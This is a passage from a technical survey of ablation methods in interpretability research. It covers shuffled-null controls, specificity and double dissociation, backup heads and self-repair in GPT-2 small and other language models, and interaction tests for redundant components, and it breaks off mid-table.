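Removing a single block from MambaVision-T lowered its accuracy on 50,000 images by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, from 82.19%. The nulls lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Before the main runs, Kousar and Zia had decided to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to zero. The same test found much larger content effects in DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image classifiers without Mamba blocks, so the test can detect such effects. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points, for some of the blocks.

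| Block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |

Ablating block L2B4 of MambaVision-T does no more harm than a perturbation unrelated to what the block computes. This is true even though L2B4 would rank first in an ordinary list of the model's important blocks, and its drop is far too large to be due to chance (p < 10⁻³⁸). Ablating L3B3 causes a drop one-fifth as large, but most of that drop depends on what the block computes. L3B3 is the only block in the model with a statistically significant content effect.

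Much of the variation between blocks comes from how sensitive the network is at each position. Perturbations of about 0.19 times the norm of the residual stream caused drops of 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. This difference can't show that attention matters more, because all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks within each stage of MambaVision, so block type and depth vary together.

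The contrast with the other two models is less clear once we allow for how little damage MambaVision's blocks do. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of a full point. Kousar and Zia therefore also compute a content share,

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

where the sums run over blocks, d is the drop from the real ablation and v is the sampling variance of C. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce every drop and 1 if the content effects are as large as the drops themselves. It was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T.

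R squares the content effects, so DeiT-Small's high share also counts blocks where the null was worse. The first layer dominates the sum, and without it the share falls to about 0.46. A negative content effect is not evidence that the behaviour needs what the block computed. It may arise because shuffling moves large values into channels that are normally small. To check for this in MambaVision, Kousar and Zia ran another null that keeps every number in its own channel and flips the signs of about half of them, and the overall result was the same.

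Using only one shuffled order can overstate content effects. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks had apparent content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one order, but 0.00 to 0.09 with ten. The result also depends on the performance measure. In log-probability, almost every block of MambaVision-T differed from its null, in one direction or the other, but the rank of the right class among the 1,000 classes changed about equally under both. Kousar and Zia conclude that the differences in log-probability reflect how confident the model is, not which classes it favours.

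A content effect of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the block. The null adds noise to the block's output but leaves that output in the sum, whereas the real ablation takes it away. Equal damage means only that the size of the drop is no evidence for the importance of what was lost. Removing several blocks together shows how much a single ablation can miss:

| Removed together from MambaVision-T | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop | Joint drop under shuffled nulls |
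|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

The joint loss is 3.7 times the sum of the single-block losses for the Mamba blocks and 7.0 times for the attention blocks. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. The curve that relates accuracy to the margin can't explain this, because if margins were normally distributed, six independent losses that sum to 2.96 points would together lower accuracy by about 3.1 points. The size of the combined perturbation isn't enough to explain it either. Perturbations from different blocks add up if they point the same way, so the nulls in the table preserve any such alignment by using one shuffled order for all the blocks of a stage. The joint nulls were only 1.6 and 2.5 times the sum of the single nulls. The attention blocks as a group therefore supply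 something the classifier needs, although the largest single drop among them was not evidence of this.

### Specificity and double dissociation

A drop that passes these checks may still come from a component that every task uses. Specificity compares the harm to the behaviour under study with the harm to other behaviours:

specificity = drop on the target task − drop on a control task

Huang used arithmetic as the control task. Removing the five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the damage to copying, which left a specificity of 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads had an average specificity of 0.011, but they varied so much that 0.139 was not clearly unusual (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task. Removing the selected heads again damaged copying more than removing the matched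 controls did, but their specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads had a specificity of 0.492 nats, well above random sets (p = 0.001).

Arithmetic is an awkward control here because GPT-2 small's accuracy on it was already zero. Measured by accuracy, every head whose ablation harmed copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying. Log-probability avoids this problem but has a milder bias in the opposite direction. A small loss of logit margin lowers log p by about 1 − p times that loss, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This factor is close to 1 on arithmetic but about 0.56 on copying, where p was typically 0.44. Equal damage to the logits therefore lowers log-probability more on arithmetic, which makes specificity to copying harder to find.

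Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (whether the information can be read from the activations), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. On this scale, the results for the GPT-2 heads show an intervention effect but don't establish either of the two stronger claims.

Neuropsychologists have a stronger test of specificity, the double dissociation, which *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to validating interpretability claims, attributes to Tim Shallice's 1988 work. In a single dissociation, damage to component A impairs task X but not task Y. A double dissociation also requires that damage to a second component, B, impairs Y but not X.

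The second half is needed because some tasks fail more easily than others. Accuracy is a nonlinear function of the margin, so ablating a component that contributes equally to two tasks can reduce accuracy much more on the harder one, which makes the component look specific to that task. If ablating another component harms the easier task more, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

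*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) gives an example of a failed test for double dissociation. Researchers removed each hidden unit of a network that repeats spoken words, one at a time, to see whether real and made-up words depended on different units. Almost every unit affected both kinds of word to a similar degree, and any that didn't all affected the same kind more. Removing unit 49 raised error rates to as high as 80%, but for both kinds of word.

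A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has a separate module for each task. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which partial damage to a small network produced crossed deficits, even though the network had no separate modules. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* gives a clearer example, in which researchers disabled single transistors in a processor that ran video games. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors stopped only one game, but the researchers say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition. A specific effect shows that one game depends on an operation and the other games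 don't, but it doesn't show what the operation is for.

### Six tasks and their circuits

Testing every circuit on every task extends double dissociation beyond two circuits and two tasks. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

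For each task, Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to estimate how much the answer depended on each part of the model. They used two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which don't need a separate run for each part. A circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the examples. They built two sets of circuits, one from whole attention heads and MLP layers and one from individual neurons inside the MLPs. They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

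Removing dozens of components damages almost any model, so they corrected the drop with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 100% intact, 20% without the circuit and 70% without the random set, the raw drop is 80 points but necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap for a task is the drop from removing its own circuit minus the average drop, on the same task, from removing each of the other five circuits.

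| Circuit made of | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Gap under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Removing the circuits in the first row hurt performance far more than removing random sets of components, but removing another task's circuit hurt about as much as removing the task's own. Comparing a circuit with random sets can't reveal this, because random sets mostly miss the components that every task uses. The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared many of their heads and MLPs, while the neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

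The makeup of the EAP-IG circuits weakens this result in two ways. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLPs, so no random set from outside it can have the same mix of heads and MLPs. A control made only of heads probably does too little damage, which would inflate the necessity score. Removing that many MLPs may also ruin every task, and the gap would then be near zero regardless of what the circuits did. Consistent with this, the addition circuit was specific in most models when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components.

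But saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and Subramani also restricted the circuits to components that appeared in every example, split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, and removed each part separately. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

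Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. The neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical example, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment for the Mary and John task on Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 256 features common to at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They infer that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, no single set of features would be necessary for the whole task, although each prompt depends on some features.

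### Components that every task needs

A component can be necessary for many tasks at once, so it may be unfair to count shared use against it. If the XOR network also had to report bit one, removing A would reduce accuracy on both tasks to 50%. A would have zero specificity, even though the network could do neither task without it. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that training may produce general-purpose operations that support many behaviours, in which case the shared components they found would be worth studying in their own right. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs.

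This objection is right about necessity. A researcher who claims only that a behaviour fails without a component doesn't need to show that the component is specific to that behaviour. Specificity is needed for the stronger claim that the component belongs to a mechanism for the behaviour. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares a shared component to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process.

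An unspecific drop may mean that both tasks need the component's information, as they need bit one from A, or that the ablation simply disrupts the network. Running the shuffled null on both tasks would help to separate these explanations. If the null does much less damage than the real ablation on each task, the component probably supplies something that both use. The pattern of errors can also help. Without unit 49, the word-repetition network made more errors on longer words, but real and made-up words were about equally difficult for it. This looks more like losing a function that both kinds of word require, such as keeping a long sequence in memory, than random disruption.

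### Necessary components and bottlenecks

To call a necessary component a bottleneck is to add a claim about the rest of the network: that no other route carries the information. (*The Neuroscience Lens* uses the word differently, for a component that many computations pass through.)

Removing a component can break a behaviour even if the component is not a bottleneck. Suppose two components, E and F, both carry bit one in an XOR network. Each outputs 1 if the bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and a later step reads the bit as 1 only if their sum is above 1.5. With both present, the sum is 0 or 2 and the network is always right. If we zero E, the sum is 0 or 1, so the later step always reads the bit as 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. Zeroing F instead causes the same 50-point drop, which is also the drop from ablating A in the original network, even though E and F are exact copies of each other.

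Replacing E with the constant 1 makes the sum 1 or 2, so the later step gets the bit right every time and accuracy returns to 100%. This works because F already carried the information in a form the network could use. No constant helps for A, because 50% is the best possible score without bit one. Searching for the best constant, as in optimal ablation, is therefore a better test for a bottleneck than using a single replacement value.

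Even this search tests only the network as trained. *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that an ablated model has no chance to adjust to the loss, so some of the damage may occur because the model has not learned to work without the component. To find out whether the information survives elsewhere, a researcher can train a small classifier to predict the feature from the remaining activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is also present outside the component, although the model may never use it there.

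Claiming that a feature is a bottleneck also requires estimating how well the model could do without the information. This is fairly easy for the Mary and John task. Without information about which name occurs twice, the model should favor neither name overall, so its average margin should be about zero. If removing a head lowers the average margin of GPT-2 small from 3.56 to only 2, either another route still carries the information or the model needs that head on only some of the prompts.

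## How backup components hide the importance of what was removed

Removing a component may cause only a small drop in performance even when the behaviour relies heavily on it, because changes elsewhere in the network make up for most of the loss. In GPT-2 small, removing the three heads that copy the right name to the output in the Mary and John task lowers the logit difference by only 5%. Later studies have identified several sources of this resilience but disagree about whether the other components start to help only after an ablation or were active all along.

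### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller explains the problem with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it, but his would have broken it otherwise, this is preemption. In both cases the bottle still breaks if Suzy doesn't throw, so asking what would have happened without her throw suggests that it made no difference.

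B1 and B2 in the XOR network are a case of preemption, since B2 contributes only when B1 is missing. The copies E and F, which both carry bit one, would be a case of overdetermination if the later step read the bit as 1 whenever their sum was above 0.5 instead of 1.5. Zeroing either copy would then leave a sum of 0 or 1, which the later step would still read correctly every time. Ablating each component in turn would therefore reveal none that carries bit one, although the network can't do the task without that bit.

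Mueller writes that under preemption, a single ablation finds the active cause and misses its backup, but this is true only if the backup is partial. Removing B1 lowers performance by 10 points because B2 covers only 80% of inputs. If B2 covered all of them, removing B1 would not change performance, and single ablations would miss both components.

Comparing the remaining components before and after an ablation can reveal preemption but not overdetermination, because a backup like B2 changes its output when B1 is removed, while a copy like F outputs the same numbers with or without E. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that components' contributions usually add up, so each one has some measurable effect. Researchers had already found preemption in GPT-2 small.

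### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with different names, but only along the direct path to the logits, so that the change did not affect other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, contributed most to the logit difference. All three attended strongly to the right name. In a separate test of copying, these heads put a given name among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

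To check whether it had missed any attention heads with the same function, "Interpretability in the Wild" removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by 5%, or about 0.18. The paper then repeated the direct-path test with the name movers removed and found other heads that now raised the logit of the right name. It called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers".

In the intact model, four of these eight heads already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the subject, which is the wrong answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later showed that when heads are ablated one at a time, these eight rank near the bottom of the model's heads in importance until the name movers are removed. Under the three-label rule, the name movers would count as redundant and most of their backups as spurious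 correlates.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups by training the model to cope with missing parts. If they were right, models trained without dropout should not have backups.

### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A head's direct effect can be calculated without an ablation. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply the head's own term by the final matrix, which gives the amount it adds to each logit. If nothing later in the model reacted to the head's removal, the logit would fall by exactly this amount. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), define self-repair as the difference between what happened and what this calculation predicts:

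self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit and an ablation removes all of it, so that ΔDE = −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.7, self-repair is −0.7 − (−2.0) = 1.3, so changes later in the model have offset 65% of the loss.

The formula is informative only about components that act directly on the output. For example, an early head might add 0.1 to the logit itself and give later heads information that adds another 1.9. Removing the head would lower the logit by 2.0, and the formula would give a self-repair of −1.9. Rushing and Nanda treat such negative values as downstream breakage, but a backup could still be present, because the logit might have fallen further without one.

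McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B, a language model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of its most likely next token. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect on this logit and measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

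For most layers in the experiments, the direct effect of ablation was larger than the total effect on most prompts. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since an ablation removes both the layer's own contribution and anything that later layers compute from it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

To find the reason, they recalculated the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. When they removed an attention layer with a large direct effect, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several MLP layers had also been lowering the logit of the likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

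Attention did most of the repair after ablations in earlier layers. But at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the response was most predictable from the direct effect, the MLPs produced almost all of it.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. They conjecture that self-repair arises because training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor models that can work without them.

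### Heads that oppose the answer

GPT-2 small also has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues found these heads and called them negative name movers. They speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty when those predictions are wrong.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

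Through this mechanism, a head that opposes the right answer can contribute to self-repair. In the Mary and John task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. The head's contribution to the logit difference becomes less negative, which partly offsets the effect of the ablation.

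McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose, as a share of the total rise across all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which had no large negative effect in the intact model and began to support the right name after the ablation.

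When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backups copy it more. It isn't clear what the backups detect. When researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most backups hardly reacted, so they must depend largely on some other part of that output.

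These two kinds of repair can give identical measurements. In both of the hypothetical networks below, a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, and one later component reacts when we remove the head.

| Later component | Its contribution before | Its contribution after | Combined logit before | Combined logit after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
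| Standing opponent | −1.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |

Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.7 in both networks. In the network with the idle backup, most of the support for the right token survives, so it is reasonable to call the head redundant. In the other network, the head was the only source of support, so none survives. The logit falls by only 0.7 there because a later component was already cancelling most of the head's contribution before the ablation. A high self-repair score is therefore not evidence of redundancy by itself. We also need to know what the later components were contributing in the intact model.

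### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

The Mary and John prompts come from a few templates, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. Because a head typically matters on few tokens, they also examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest.

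Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing such a head still caused a small, noticeable drop on average. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, self-repair for the same head ranged from much less than its direct effect to much more. When it was more, the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 had substantial direct effects, but their size on a given token had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to follow a simple rule or have a single explanation.

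Self-repair probably doesn't prevent ablation from finding the main heads in a circuit, because a few heads are so much more important than the others that partial repair rarely hides them. If self-repair offsets 70% of a head's direct effect of 3.0, ablating that head still lowers the logit by 0.9, far more than ablating a typical head would. Self-repair could still hide borderline heads, or even important heads on narrow tasks where the repair may be nearly complete.

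Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the residual stream acts as a guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the first to do so leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If we remove that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. Consistent with this, when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. A head in GPT-2 medium also contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, they had the impression that other components do not compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, though they did not report a systematic test.

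### Repair by rescaling

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization step, usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm, rather than from other heads or neurons. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows.

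Suppose that we ablate a head in the last layer and that nothing else reacts. The head's removal changes the logit by ΔDE, and the new divisor then multiplies the result by S/S′:

new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 14, ΔDE is −2.0 and S/S′ is 1.05, the new logit is 1.05 × (14 − 2.0) = 12.6. The logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0, so the rescaling repairs 0.6 of the drop.

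Ablation usually shortens the residual stream because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda measured this shortening for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1, meaning the stream got shorter, on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of replacement value therefore affects the amount of repair as well as the damage.

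Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token has the highest logit. It makes the drop in a logit smaller but can't correct a wrong answer, whereas a backup head can by supplying the missing name.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, but they warn against taking the number as precise. On some tokens the direct effect is so small that the percentage becomes enormous, so they used only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. For example, values of −50%, 20% and 300% average 90%, but clipped to 0%, 20% and 100%, they average 40%.

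### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda found that some individual neurons act like the negative heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. They call this erasure. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

To look for such neurons, they ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and found the neuron responsible for the largest share of the repair on each. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total contribution would hide the neuron's opposing effect.

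A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet a single neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied by token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out, so erasure neurons are only part of the response.

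### Ablation as a dose

Negative heads and erasure neurons both counteract other components even when nothing has been ablated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair in general works this way. They claim that an ablation releases a relationship between components that was already present in the intact model, rather than recruiting anything.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't test this claim well. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of a component's signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

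Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two partners, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +2, which doubles the original signal. Zero ablation does not simply remove the information in either case.

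Mean ablation is neutral on average if the set of statements is balanced, but not for every pair. If the overall mean is 4 and a particular pair has activations of 5 and 4.6, the dose for the true statement is −4. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that zero, mean and resample ablation each give different prompts different doses that the researcher didn't choose.

They then measured how other components, mostly single neurons but also some directions in the output of heads and MLPs, contributed to the verdict at each dose. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall, E, is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. E includes effects through later components, which a direct effect leaves out.

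For doses between −1 and 1, they found that E was close to a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

The slope γ is how much the direction's contribution changes per unit of the core's signal, and "own" is the direction's contribution when that signal is zero. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers reduced and then reversed the core's signal.

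Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of each direction's range, and the predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. They point out that other smooth curves might fit as well. The size of the slope also correlated with the fixed weights connecting the core to each direction (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), as one would expect if the relationship existed before the intervention.

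### Release or recruitment

The straight line is evidence against a component that stays inactive until the core's signal falls below some threshold and then switches on. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If each pair had its own threshold and the thresholds were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line.

The results also don't rule out idle backups. If we treat the head in the earlier table as the core, the standing opponent has own = 0 and γ = −1.3, which gives −1.3 at a dose of 1 and 0 at a dose of 0. An idle backup that responds gradually has own = 1.3 and γ = −1.3, which gives 0 at a dose of 1 and 1.3 at a dose of 0. The slopes are equal, so both count as counterweights. To judge whether the core is redundant, we need the value of "own", which shows whether a component can support the answer without the core.

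In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task follow the law, and that all seven are counterweights. They infer that the backup Wang and colleagues saw was the release of an existing relationship. That may be right, but we would also expect a negative slope from the backups McDougall and colleagues describe, which attend to a name less while the name movers are copying it. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, because a head that the name movers suppress has a standing relationship with them and also starts supplying the name once they are removed.

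*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports each kind of repair separately. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, excluding heads that suppress copying. Later changes restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this, 0.32 came from the suppressing heads suppressing less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLPs, and about 0.14 from rescaling. The suppressing heads had originally subtracted only 0.41, so they could not have accounted for all the repair even if they had stopped suppressing entirely. The 0.51 is a net figure and may include the effect of erasure neurons erasing less. It is an upper limit on what idle backups contributed only if no other component lowered the logit difference further.

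Gupta and colleagues also found that repair depends on model size. They compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair was about 0.55, so removing the heads slightly increased the logit difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by about 0.38. One reason is that suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression that ablation could remove. At least on this task, a near-zero drop is therefore weaker evidence that the ablated heads are unimportant in the small model than in the large one.

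The studies also give very different figures for rescaling:

| Study | Share due to rescaling | Share of what | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | around 30% | the head's direct effect, with each value clipped | resampling one head on ordinary text |
| Gupta and colleagues | about 14% | total repair of the logit difference | zeroing ten heads on the Mary and John task |
| Ahmad and colleagues | at most 4.5% | the change in later directions' contributions | swapping the core's signal on true/false statements |

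These percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. In the earlier example, rescaling repaired 0.6 after the loss of a direct effect of 2.0, or 30% of the lost effect. If other components had brought total repair to 1.3, the same 0.6 would be 46% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda use both descriptions, writing in one place that rescaling explains up to around 30% of self-repair.

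The interventions also differ in their effect on the residual stream, which probably matters more. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, but swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a similar statement need not. The low figure from Ahmad and colleagues therefore shows that rescaling can't explain the counterweights in their experiment, but rescaling could still matter when someone deletes a head. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding S at its original value during the ablation, which removes this source of repair and leaves only the reactions of other components.

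## Testing for redundancy by removing components together

A backup can hide another component's importance only while the backup is in place. If a researcher removes both, the backup can no longer compensate for the other component. Comparing the resulting drop in performance with the drops from removing each component alone can therefore reveal redundancy that neither single removal shows.

### The interaction of two components

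The interaction of components X and Y is the part of their joint drop that the single drops don't account for:

interaction = drop(X and Y) − drop(X) − drop(Y)

In the XOR network, removing B1 alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, and removing B2 alone doesn't change it. When both are removed, nothing carries bit two and accuracy falls by 50 points, to 50%, so the interaction is 50 − 10 − 0 = 40 points. Removing C alone doesn't change accuracy either, but C's interaction with every other component is zero.

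| Removed together | Joint drop | Sum of single drops | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B1 and C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B2 and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B1 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The same test distinguishes B1 from D, the component that another XOR network needs on a fifth of its inputs. Removing either one alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, but D has no backup, so removing it with another component wouldn't produce an excess like the one for B1 and B2. The interaction of A and B1 is negative because the XOR needs both bits. Once bit one is missing, accuracy is at chance, so removing B1 can't lower it further.

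In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared removing pairs of units with removing each unit alone, using a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. For some pairs in the first hidden layer, removing both units reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two individual drops. This effect was strongest for units 4 and 16. Another pair appears to have been partly redundant for the digit 6, because the network still recognised more than half of the 6s when either unit was missing, but not when both were.

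Meyes and colleagues concluded that some units represent the same features. Their results fit this explanation, but the curve relating accuracy to the margin can produce the same pattern without any backup. The joint effect also exceeded the sum of the separate effects when removing units improved accuracy. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when they were removed separately.

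### AND, OR and additive arrangements

The sign of an interaction depends on how later parts of the network combine the outputs of the two components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for one component to combine inputs from several others. Two are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use. An AND gate requires every input, while an OR gate requires only one. The third is additive, with each input contributing separately to a sum.

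Suppose a receiver with two senders contributes 10 points to performance. The table shows what happens when we remove senders from a working run or restore them in a corrupted run where neither sender has its correct activation.

| Arrangement | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one | Gain from restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
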